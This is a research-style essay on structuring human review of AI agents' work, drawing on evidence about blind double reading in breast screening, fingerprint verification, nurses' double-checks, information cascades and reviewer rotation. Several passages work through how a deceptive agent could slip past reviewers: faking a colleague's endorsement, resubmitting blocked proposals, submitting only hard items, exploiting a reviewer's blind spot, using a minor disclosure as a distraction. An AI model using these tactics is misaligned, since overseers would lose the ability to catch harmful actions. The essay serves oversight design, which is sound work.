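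An AI's account usually includes reasons as well as a verdict, so Berger and colleagues made 16 further comparisons in which the advised people also saw an explanation. The separated design was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three less accurate results all came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Separation is of little use if the reviewer cannot judge the work unaided. The tiebreaker's skill also mattered. Compared with receiving AI advice, weak performers gained 17 points when a strong performer broke the ties and lost about one point when another weak performer did.

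### Why the AI's verdict should not count as a vote

In these datasets the AI judged something it had not made, such as a photograph of a skin lesion. An AI agent that submits its own work for approval has in effect already judged it acceptable, and if the work is harmful, that judgment is wrong. The relevant results are therefore those for cases where the AI was wrong, and 77% accuracy across all cases is no reassurance about the harmful ones.

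Suppose two human reviewers each miss 10% of harmful items, independently of each other, and the agent always votes to approve. Under the confirmation tree, a harmful item passes if the first reviewer misses it (10%), or if the first reviewer catches it and the tiebreaker misses it (90% × 10% = 9%). The total is 19%, nearly twice the miss rate of one reviewer working alone. If the agent has no vote and either reviewer can stop the item, only 1% of harmful items pass. With the earlier mix of easy and hard items, 13.2% pass with the agent's vote and 6.8% without it.

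So a company should keep the separation but not decide by vote. One human objection should be enough to hold the item until another person has examined the raw evidence.

The agent's account can still be useful when it goes against the agent's apparent interest. If it discloses a risk that the reviewers overlooked, they should look again, but they should give the agent's reassurances very little weight. Even a candid account should not limit what the reviewers examine, because an agent could disclose a small flaw to distract from a large one.

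### Giving the account to one reviewer only

A company might not want to withhold the AI's account from every reviewer, since it may contain useful information. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, models this choice for an academic journal whose editor can give an AI-generated assessment of a manuscript to both human reviewers, one or neither.

In the model, human reviews are valuable for what they add to the assessment. If both reviewers read the AI's account of its work, they can make the same mistakes, investigate the same areas and miss the same problems. Giving the account to only one reviewer can be the best policy if it improves that reviewer's own investigation, because the editor then gets one AI-assisted investigation and one independent human investigation.

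A much simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how the answer depends on the quality of the AI's report. A reviewer without the report misses 30% of harmful items. A reviewer with the report misses 5% of harmful items when the report points to the problem, but 60% when the report is falsely reassuring. The reviewers work separately, and an item gets through only if both miss it.

| Share of harmful items with a falsely reassuring report | Neither reviewer has it | One has it | Both have it |
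|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% get through | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 9% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 9% | 14.7% | 28.9% |

With these figures, giving the report to only one of the two reviewers is best if the report is falsely reassuring on between about 6% and 45% of harmful items. A good independent tool might fall in that range or below it. An account by the AI that produced the harmful work probably falls well above it, because the AI's mistakes or deceit carry over into what it writes. In that case, neither reviewer should see the account before recording a judgement.

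Releasing a report late does not remove all of its influence. Gans points out that knowing in advance which issues it will check can change what reviewers investigate. A security specialist who expects an AI report on memory errors may not look for them. A company could avoid this by making the specialist responsible for those errors too, or by not announcing what the report covers. The best policy also depends on how AI affects reviewers' effort, whether they comply and what monitoring costs. Journals could compare policies by randomly varying who receives the AI report.

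Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, recommend nearly the opposite. They propose that a journal run its own AI review, let the authors reply, and show both documents to every human reviewer. They accept that this makes the reviewers' errors more alike and give a formula for how much. Let w be the weight that a reviewer gives the AI's review, A the variance of the AI's error and H the variance of the reviewer's own error:

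error correlation = w²A / (w²A + (1 − w)²H)

Suppose the AI and the reviewers are equally accurate. If each reviewer gives the AI's judgment a weight of 20%, the correlation between the reviewers' errors is only about 0.06, so a little reliance does little harm. The correlation rises to 0.5 at a weight of 50%, which makes three reviewers equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and to 0.94 at a weight of 80%. In one numerical example, two reviewers who give the AI a weight of 20% and have 50% more time per paper are slightly more accurate than three reviewers without AI, even though the AI is less accurate than any of the people.

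In the model, the AI overrates papers as often as it underrates them. That may be a reasonable assumption for a tool that a journal has tested, but it is a poor one for an agent's account of its own work, where the errors that matter all make approval more likely.

### Whether shared AI help makes people's errors more alike

Neither model establishes how far people adopt an AI's mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect among forecasters. Spiro gave three older AI models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for panels, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so asking a second or third company's model adds little.

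That figure probably overstates the blind spots the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Two perfect forecasters who both put 50% on every toss of a fair coin would therefore make identical errors, because nobody can predict the toss. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, which suggests that unpredictable events don't fully explain the models' figure. However, the human correlations come from other research that used different questions.

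Spiro then asked whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The forecasts had moved in the models' direction, but no more than one would expect from people learning more about the likely outcomes. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it cannot rule out some spread. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Three months is also a short time for habits to change.

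Spiro also found, from limited data, that even before ChatGPT, people's errors followed the models' pattern across five subject areas. If the models learned these biases from human writing, people and AI would share some errors even when reviewers hadn't read the AI's account.

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 336 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China to learn lung cancer diagnosis with or without AI help, and then to diagnose 30 scans with or without it. The AI marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer. They then grouped the trainees into imaginary committees of three and calculated how accurate a majority vote would be. They compared this with the accuracy the same committees would reach if their members' errors were independent. The difference, which they call the dependence penalty, measures how much accuracy the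 committee loses through shared errors.

The penalty was 5.1 percentage points for trainees who never had AI help and 2.3 points for those who had it only while diagnosing. Shared help had made their errors less alike. In a second experiment of 240 other trainees, some had AI help on the first 15 scans and then lost it. Their penalty on the remaining scans was 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 points for trainees who had never had help.

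These results are compatible with Spiro's, because AI models can make very similar errors without passing them on, as long as people reject enough of the wrong answers. The trainees departed from the AI's classification in 67% of judgements where it was wrong and in only 23% where it was right. Without help, many of them had misread the same difficult scans, and the AI's correct answers removed some of those shared mistakes. Whether an AI makes people's errors more or less alike depends on whether it adds more shared mistakes than it corrects.

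The trainees worked under good conditions. They could see the scan throughout, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 cases, and the best performers won a prize. Someone who reads an agent's summary instead of its logs cannot see the original evidence and, on harmful items, cannot count on the AI being mostly right either.

Even so, AI help during diagnosis raised the share of cancers that trainees missed by 8.3 percentage points, from about 21% to 29%. Their overall accuracy still rose because they raised fewer false alarms. The dependence penalty counts both kinds of error, so it does not show whether committees would have missed fewer cancers. For reviewers whose main job is to catch harmful items, making less similar errors would not be worth missing more of those items.

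Help during training had a different effect. Trainees who learned with the AI and then worked without it were individually more accurate than those who never had it, but their penalty was higher, at 6.4 points. If a company trains all its reviewers on examples annotated by one AI, their errors may become more alike even when they review without AI help.

### How people handle wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system recommends. In another part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The suggestions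 helped people adopt the AI's correct answers but gave them no clear help in catching its mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight. The participants were members of the public, and experts might do better.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that small details of a review form can affect how well people catch errors. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked suggested values for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to supply the correct figure. Those who had to supply the figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and bonus payments had no consistent effect.

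If an objection requires a written justification while an approval takes one click, the form encourages approval. Both verdicts should take about the same effort. Reviewers should have to do extra paperwork when they change an objection to an approval after reading the AI's account, because a little reluctance is useful at that point.

### Reviewers who privately consult the same AI

This separation fails if the security specialist pastes the raw code into a chatbot and asks whether it looks safe. The specialist then reads a new account of the work, written by a chatbot built on the same model as the agent or a similar one, before recording a judgement. If the engineer does the same, the two reviewers are sharing an AI assistant without the company knowing.

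Academic peer review shows how common AI-generated reviews can become. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI, so this figure is not a count of rule violations.

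At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, some reviewers explicitly agreed to a policy that forbade language models. The organisers distributed specially marked PDFs to detect violations. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. The true share was probably higher, since the marks cannot detect a reviewer who retypes a passage into a language model or describes the paper to it in their own words. A company therefore cannot rely on an explicit promise to keep AI out of reviews, even from people who understand the technology.

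AI-written reports can badly affect individual decisions. In *What to do about AI referee reports*, Gans describes receiving five reports on one of his papers. A detector classified two as entirely AI-generated and a third as AI-generated except for its opening description of the paper. This is one anecdote, and Gans notes that detectors also flag reports by reviewers who took their own notes and used AI only to write them up. Still, the editor may have had far fewer than five opinions to rely on.

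When Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 of the papers, the AI reviews of the same paper were more alike in content and wording than the human reviews. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Similar text and scores do not prove that the AI reviewers share errors, but we would expect such similarity if they had similar blind spots.

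Privately consulting a chatbot also gives the AI under review a way to influence the reviewer through that chatbot. Baumann and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. An agent's code comments or test names might similarly sway a reviewer's chatbot, even if the reviewer never reads them.

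A ban is therefore not enough, and the company has to make the rule easy to follow and to check. Reviewers could record their first judgement on a computer without access to outside AI tools, and then use an approved tool whose output the company logs. Bhargava and colleagues argue that an official tool reduces the temptation to use a private one and lets a journal measure the tool's influence, which it cannot do when reviewers use AI tools secretly. Gans's model partly supports this argument. In the model, sharing an official assessment can improve review if it replaces private tools that make similar errors, but giving it to one reviewer may still be better than giving it to both. A company could therefore give one reviewer the approved tool and the other no AI tool.

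### The context that reviewers lose

Reviewers need some of what the agent writes to understand its work. The code change may look dangerous until the reviewer learns that another program now handles the missing alerts. Without that explanation, a careful reviewer may object to a safe change, or spend hours working out what they could have read in one sentence of the summary. Xu and colleagues found that AI suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. A reviewer who has raw logs but no hypothesis may overlook the important line.

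Most of this context can come from staff rather than the agent. The case manager can supply the original request, a system diagram and a list of what the monitor must detect, all written before the agent began work. If the reviewer still cannot understand the change, the manager can release individual facts in neutral wording, such as the name of the program that now handles the alerts. The reviewer can then check whether that program does handle them.

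Releasing the full account after the first judgement recovers more of the lost information, but probably not all of it. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a correct AI changed their minds only about a third of the time. Reviewers who stick to their first judgement are harder to mislead, but they are also less likely to correct a mistake when the account is accurate. If the first reviewer has approved a change and the account then reveals a problem, the company should not rely on that reviewer to reverse the approval. The case manager should send the problem and the raw records to someone who has not yet given a verdict.

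## Blind and parallel review by people who cannot see each other's verdicts

The three people who approved the change to the monitor reviewed it one after another, so even with raw logs to read, the security specialist would have known that the engineer was satisfied before starting. In parallel review, the software would give all three the same material at the same time and hide each verdict until everyone had recorded one.

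Reviews can also be blind when they happen at different times. A specialist who looks at the change two days after the engineer is still blind if the engineer's verdict stays hidden until the specialist has decided. Reviewing in sequence does harm only because the second reviewer usually learns what the first one thought.

### When it makes sense to ignore your own evidence

A reviewer who is neither lazy nor timid can still follow the others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of research on how sensible people end up copying each other. In an information cascade, the choices of earlier people outweigh a person's own evidence, so that person's best choice is the same whatever the evidence suggests.

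Their simplest model fits the three approvers well if we replace the manager with a third reviewer who can read code. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each reviewer examines it and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. The reviewers decide one after another, and each wants to be right. They see the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

1. The engineer has nothing else to go on and follows his own impression. His approval therefore reveals that the impression was favourable.
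2. The specialist approves if her impression is favourable too. If it is unfavourable, it cancels out the engineer's, and she is left with even odds and tosses a coin.
3. The third reviewer sees two approvals, but her own impression is unfavourable. She knows that a safe proposal gets two approvals 59.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.85) and a harmful one 19.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.65). The two approvals therefore make the proposal about three times as likely to be safe as harmful. After she takes her own impression into account, the chance that it is safe is still 57%, so she approves.

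She would also have approved with a favourable impression, so others learn nothing from her approval. Every later reviewer would face the same choice. In this example, the reviewers unanimously approve 19.5% of harmful proposals, however many people sign after the second. Three reviewers who judged blind and followed their own impressions would unanimously approve only 2.7%.

In the model, both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A reviewer who thinks it much worse to approve a harmful change than to delay a safe one should object when the chance of harm is 43%. But earlier approvals can outweigh much stronger evidence than this. Suppose that one proposal in twenty is harmful, and that each reviewer misses 10% of harmful proposals and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. A reviewer who works alone and thinks she has found a flaw should put the chance of harm at 49%. If she has also seen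 two approvals and believes they are independent, she should put it at only 1%. If the second reviewer copied the first, the right figure is 9%, but she cannot tell whether that happened.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with a group whose members can see each other's evidence as well as their choices. Evidence then keeps accumulating, and the group eventually settles on the right answer. So reviewers who share test results and logs should do less damage than reviewers who share verdicts, provided that nobody shares only the results that support a verdict.

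Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence. In the example, a single objection from someone known to have judged blind would make the next reviewer with an unfavourable impression object too.

It is less clear how often people behave like this. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), people guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which it was rational to follow the others. But Huck and Oechssler's *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999) tested whether people were reasoning this way, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better. Perhaps many reviewers would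 trust their own judgment more than the model assumes, but a company only has to rely on that if its reviewers work in sequence and see earlier verdicts.

### Better individual answers, worse majorities

Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested how much sequential judgement harms a group's decision. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), they had groups of 10 to 14 people answer 30 two-choice questions on computers, such as which of two shapes was larger or which of two paintings was a Van Gogh. In one condition people could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer, and in the other they could not.

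Frey and van de Rijt's *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”* reports results for the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly on their own. Groups whose members answered independently reached a correct majority 179 times out of 200, compared with 160 times for groups whose members saw the earlier answers. The independent groups did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other.

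Yet seeing the earlier answers made individuals more accurate on average. People who would have guessed badly often copied a correct answer, but when the first few people were wrong, many later people were wrong too. An organisation that measured only individual accuracy would conclude that showing the earlier verdicts had improved its reviews.

In an online experiment with groups of up to 100 people, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on difficult questions showed no tendency to reverse, even after 100 people had answered. Adding reviewers to the end of a sequence therefore doesn't fix mistakes on difficult items, where a company most needs them fixed.

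The result changed on questions that most people got wrong by themselves. In the laboratory, independent groups reached a correct majority on 35% of these questions, compared with 57.5% for groups that saw earlier answers, although chance could explain that difference. In the online groups of 100, the figures were 9% and 30%. Smaller online groups did not benefit from seeing earlier answers. The evidence is thin because Frey and van de Rijt designed the experiments for easier questions and included only a few that most people got wrong, but their model predicts the reversal. If most people are wrong about something, a large group of independent people will almost certainly vote for the wrong answer.

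This is a problem for blind review when it combines verdicts by majority vote, because the harmful proposals that matter most may be the ones that most reviewers would approve. Suppose each of three blind reviewers misses 82% of the hard items, as in the earlier example. The group stops only 9% of those items if two reviewers must object, but 45% if one objection is enough.

### Who can block a proposal

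The company needs a rule for combining two blind reviewers' verdicts into one decision. The table below assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of harmful proposals and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are harmful. In arbitration, a third person with the same error rates decides whenever the first two disagree.

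| Rule | Harmful proposals missed | False alarms on safe proposals | Harmful proposals approved, out of 50 | Safe proposals blocked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% | 5 | 48 |
| Either of two may block | 1% | 9.75% | 0.5 | 93 |
| Both must block | 19% | 0.25% | 9.5 | 2 |
| Arbitration of disagreements | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1.4 | 7 |

Suppose two independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful proposals and approve 95% of safe ones. If either can block a proposal, 1% of harmful proposals and about 90% of safe ones get through. If both must agree to block, nearly all safe proposals get through, but so do 19% of harmful ones, almost twice as many as with one reviewer. A company that requires agreement before it stops an AI's action would therefore be safer with one reviewer.

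Arbitration seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, since it reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer. Evidence from breast screening offers some support. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) note that recalling every woman whom either reader flags necessarily increases false alarms, and that arbitration or discussion between the readers can reduce or avoid the problem. In three studies that the guidelines pooled, single readers found 75% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of healthy women, while two readers with arbitration or discussion found 83% and cleared 96%. The margins of error overlap widely, and all three studies used film rather than digital images.

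The table overstates the benefit of arbitration because it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. With the earlier mix of easy and hard items, each reviewer still misses 10% overall, and two blind reviewers miss 6.8% if either can block. If an arbiter from the same pool settles their disagreements, the miss rate rises to 9.3%, barely better than one reviewer alone. When only one of the two reviewers catches a hard item, the arbiter usually finds it hard too and sides with the one who missed it.

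The arbiter's workload makes this worse. In the table's example, the two reviewers disagree on 99 of the 1,000 proposals, and 90 of those are safe. An arbiter who correctly overrules nine objections in ten may get used to overruling them.

The arbiter should get the objector's written reasons, more time than the first two reviewers had, and a different kind of evidence from theirs. If these cut the arbiter's miss rate on hard items from 82% to 30%, the overall miss rate falls from 9.3% to 7.7%. It also helps to let an objection stand unless the arbiter can explain why the suspected harm cannot happen. A manager who does not read code could not do this job, but could still decide whether a safe change is worth making.

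### What blinding did in breast screening

The largest body of evidence on blind second opinions comes from breast screening. In many European countries, two trained readers examine each woman's X-rays, and the service recalls her for further tests if they suspect cancer. A recall corresponds to an objection in AI review, and a missed cancer corresponds to approving a harmful item.

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. The centres' software had a blinding option that replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". The second reader worked blind for 34% of the women. At every centre, a third reader or a group arbitrated when the two readers disagreed.

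When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if that verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden, so second readers apparently copied some of the recalls. Blind reading was also associated with fewer recalls after arbitration. Among 60-year-old women, the odds of recall with blind reading were 0.923 times those with visible verdicts at a first screening, and 0.871 times at later screenings. The raw difference was two recalls per 1,000 women. The odds of finding a cancer were 1.029 times as high with blind reading, but the plausible range was 0.970 to 1.089, so blinding may have made no difference to detection.

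Centres were not randomly assigned to blind or open reading, and they may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind, even though first readers had no earlier verdict to copy. The gap was 2.6 per 1,000, at least as large as the final difference in recalls. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their verdict, or that the blind centres were different. They adjusted for differences between centres and found a similar effect on recalls within the six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are less likely to be the full explanation.

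They identified only one earlier study directly comparing the two methods in a screening programme, and its result on recalls was the opposite. From July 2009 to July 2011, radiologists in the south of the Netherlands switched between blind and open second reading every month. They read 44,491 sets of images blind and 42,996 with the first verdict visible, and the programme followed the women for two years to count the cancers it had missed. The programme found 83% of cancers with blind reading and 76% with open reading. Blind reading also led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found per 1,000 women, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer. Women were not randomly assigned to a method, but the same programme used both, so the comparison is fairer than one between different centres.

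The two countries handled disagreements differently, which can explain why recalls went up in one and down in the other. Blinding made readers disagree more often in both. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so more disagreement meant more recalls. In England, a woman whom both readers flagged was usually recalled directly, but disagreements went to arbiters, who cleared some of the women. When a second reader copied the first reader's decision to recall, the case usually skipped the arbiters, so hiding the first verdict sent more of these cases to them.

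The Dutch team later asked a third radiologist to review the disagreements and decide who should have been recalled. With this arbitration, blind reading would have found only 76% of cancers, the same share as open reading without arbitration, although with fewer recalls. Losing the whole gain in detection fits the English result and the calculation above, in which an arbiter from the same pool undid most of the second reviewer's work. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, had already warned that a panel of arbiters may miss some lesions that later prove malignant.

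The most important question for AI oversight is whether seeing an earlier approval discourages a later objection, and the results from the two countries differ. There was apparently no such effect in England. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had passed, the second reader recalled about 2.3% whether or not the verdict was visible. In the Netherlands, seeing a pass probably did discourage recalls. First readers saw no verdict under either method, so unless they changed their own behaviour, the extra recalls under blind reading must have come from second readers who flagged women the first reader had passed. One possible reason for the difference is that about 95% of English first readings were passes, so seeing another gave the second reader very little information. An approval from a respected engineer who often objects would influence a second reviewer more.

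### How alike blind readers' mistakes remain

Later Dutch figures allow a rough check on how independent blind readers are. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings in which two radiologists read blind and either could recall the patient. Adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842.

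Over two years, 866 of these women turned out to have cancer. The first readers had missed 250 of them, or 29%. If the second readers, who worked blind, were about as good and their misses were independent, they would also have missed 29% of those 250. They missed 168, or 67%. Some of those 168 cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening, so the 67% overstates how often skilled people overlook the same visible sign. It is still the relevant figure for a company, which cares about every harmful item that gets through, whatever the reason.

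### Blinding that depends on willpower

Several screening programmes have relied on second readers not to look at the first reader's verdict. In Duijm and colleagues' *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), full blinding was too complex with film, so Dutch second readers tried not to see the first opinion before deciding. Duijm and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known it anyway. Even with the English software, a second reader could look up the first verdict in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think this was rare because readers had so little time.

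In Scottish breast cancer screening, the second reader starts blind but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2024), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of images read this way. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. This suggests that second readers did look at the first opinion, because their colleague's relative experience would probably not have mattered so much otherwise.

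Agreement between readers had no significant association with how many cancers the service found or how many women it recalled, so the influence did no visible harm. Less agreement meant more work for the arbiters. De Vries and colleagues think that access to the first opinion may help newly qualified readers, but warn that it reduces independent evaluation and may lower detection. A company could give new reviewers the same help by showing them the senior colleague's verdict after they have recorded their own. Arbiters, too, should read the reasons for each verdict without knowing whose they are. *Arbitration guidance* for UK breast screening services describes arbitration by a third reader alone or by a small panel, and seniority could sway the panel as easily as it sways a second reader.

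### Verifying fingerprints

The FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield was also a failure of sequential review. After the first examiner declared a fingerprint match, two more FBI examiners and an independent expert appointed by the court confirmed it. All three knew that someone had already declared a match. The Spanish police, who had doubted the match from early on, eventually traced the print to someone else.

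In blind verification, a second fingerprint examiner compares the prints without knowing what the first one concluded. The FBI Laboratory adopted it for some kinds of comparison after the Mayfield case. The laboratory has to include comparisons that the first examiner judged to be non-matches or inconclusive. If it sent only matches for verification, the verifier would know the first verdict from being asked, even with the first examiner's signature covered up.

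The same leak occurs in any company that sends an AI's proposal to the security specialist only after the engineer has approved it. Parallel review avoids this, because the specialist gets every proposal. If that costs too much, the company can send the specialist the approved proposals plus a good share of the rejected ones.

An experiment that Bradford Ulery and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011 suggests how much a blind verifier might catch. They had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of fingerprints. The examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of the comparisons where one was possible, and missed a true match in 7.5%. No two examiners declared the same false match, so a blind verifier would probably have caught all of them, along with most of the missed matches. But the experiment did not include verifiers who knew the first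 verdict, so it doesn't show how much the blinding itself contributes.

In 2009, Glenn Langenburg and colleagues compared people who knew an earlier conclusion with people who did not. Contrary to what advocates of blinding would expect, the experts who knew it gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones, apparently because they became more cautious. Novices who were given a wrong conclusion tended to follow it. Reviewing the actions of AI agents is a new job, and most people who do it today are probably closer to the novices.

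### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient separately, and the two then compare their answers. A 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues in *BMJ Quality & Safety* reported how often nurses do this, based on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital.

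The hospital's rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses fully completed more than 90% of these checks, but only 36, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had calculated. Westbrook and colleagues call these checks "primed".

Where the rules required a double-check, doses that got one were about as likely to contain an error as doses that did not (odds ratio 0.89, plausible range 0.65 to 1.21). Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to tell whether independence would have helped. Doses that nurses double-checked without being required to had fewer errors, perhaps because nurses paid more attention to checks they had chosen to do.

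These nurses need not have been careless. Saying "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" to a colleague nearby is natural and saves time on a busy ward. The engineer and the specialist probably share an office and a chat channel, so a rule against discussing open proposals will often fail for the same reason. It is safer to have the software collect the second answer before revealing the first, and to require a substantive answer, such as a list of the commands the new monitor will ignore, rather than a tick.

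### Tumours do not choose how to appear

All of this evidence comes from settings where the thing under review does not react to the reviewers. Dense tissue or a very small lesion makes a cancer hard to see, but a tumour's appearance does not change in response to what radiologists overlook. A deceptive AI agent could learn to submit only items that all its reviewers find hard, and blinding does not protect against that.

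The rule for combining verdicts then matters even more. On the hard items from the earlier example, a single reviewer would miss 82%, while two blind reviewers who could each block an item would miss 67%. If an arbiter from the same pool settled their disagreements, 91% would be missed, so the company would do better with a single reviewer.

An agent can also resubmit a blocked proposal. If each new version of a harmful proposal had an independent 1% chance of passing two blind reviewers, the agent would have an even chance of getting one through within 69 attempts. After blocking a proposal, a company should therefore examine later ones more closely, rather than send each to reviewers who know nothing of the last. This means telling reviewers something about an earlier verdict, which blinding would normally forbid. The case manager can pass on the technical content of the objection, which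 is the useful part, without saying how the reviewers voted.

On the other hand, blind review protects against fabricated endorsements, a trick that radiologists never face. In the incident that AISI reported, an agent invented a colleague who endorsed its code. This trick works only where reviewers expect to see each other's opinions. If a blind reviewer reads in a proposal that the security team has already approved it, the reviewer knows that either someone leaked the verdict or the claim is false, and should report it in both cases.

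Radiologists also get a better measure of their performance than reviewers of AI can expect. Most missed cancers become apparent within a few years, so the Dutch and English researchers could count them. If three people approve a harmful change to a monitor, the mistake might never be discovered, particularly if the change makes the monitor less likely to raise the alarm.

No published trial appears to compare blind with sequential human review of an AI agent's behaviour. Berger and colleagues probably come closest, but they studied whether people should see an AI's verdict, not each other's. A company that already sends each proposal to two people could run such a trial by mixing proposals with known flaws into the real ones, showing the second reviewer the first reviewer's verdict on a random half of them all, and counting how many of the known flaws both reviewers miss in each half.

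## Rotating reviewers and assigning them at random

Blind review stops the security specialist from learning what the engineer thought of a particular proposal. It does little about the habits people form over a year of reviewing the same agent's work, and companies can rotate reviewers to break those habits.

An engineer who has approved a hundred sound proposals from one agent will probably trust it more and read the next one faster. That trust is partly reasonable, because a good record is evidence, but it may persist after the developer updates the model behind the agent and the record no longer applies. Two reviewers who always work together may also start leaving parts of the code to each other without saying so, until nobody reads some of it. The agent may also adapt to one reviewer. If the company trains it only on that person's approvals, the training will favour whatever that person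 tends to let through, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

In scheduled rotation, a reviewer works on one system for a fixed term, such as six months, and then hands it over. This ends long relationships, but everyone knows the schedule, so a manager with a doubtful proposal can wait for a lenient reviewer's turn. In random assignment, software draws a reviewer from a pool for each proposal, so nobody can choose or predict the reviewer. Late disclosure keeps the reviewer's name secret until the review starts or the verdict is in, which leaves less time to lobby the reviewer or tailor the proposal to them. The company can combine random assignment with late disclosure, as long as the agent has no control over the draw and the software logs every redraw. The log is needed because a manager could in effect choose the reviewer by asking for a new name whenever someone is "too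 busy".

### Ten reviewers and one blind spot

Suppose a company has ten reviewers, and only one of them overlooks a certain kind of flaw. If that person reviews all the agent's work, the flaw gets through every time. If the company draws one reviewer at random for each proposal, the flaw gets through one time in ten. If all ten reviewers overlook the flaw, it gets through every time, whoever the company draws.

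The table below extends the example to other flaws and to pairs of reviewers who judge separately.

| Reviewers who overlook the flaw, out of ten | Passes one reviewer drawn at random | Passes two drawn at random, if either can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 22% |
| 8 | 80% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Random assignment therefore protects against weaknesses peculiar to a person and does nothing about shared difficulty.

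Random assignment may not lower the average miss rate, even for a flaw that only one reviewer in ten overlooks. A company that picked a permanent reviewer without knowing about the blind spot would also have had a one-in-ten chance of picking that person. But a permanent reviewer would miss either all flaws of this kind or none. With random assignment, most of them are caught, and after the first discovery the company can search its past approvals for others. Random assignment does lower the average if the agent has learned one reviewer's blind spot and tries to exploit it, because the agent can no longer count on getting that reviewer.

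Random assignment can also weaken review if an agent can resubmit a blocked proposal and have a reviewer drawn again at random each time. If one reviewer in ten would pass a flawed proposal, an agent that submits it ten times has a 65% chance of reaching that reviewer. A blocked proposal should therefore go back to the person who blocked it. Any additional reviewer should also be able to block it, but not to overrule the first objection.

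### Bribery among strangers

Much of the experimental evidence on rotation concerns corruption. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts where bribery was a risk. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a game at the University of Bonn and was published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

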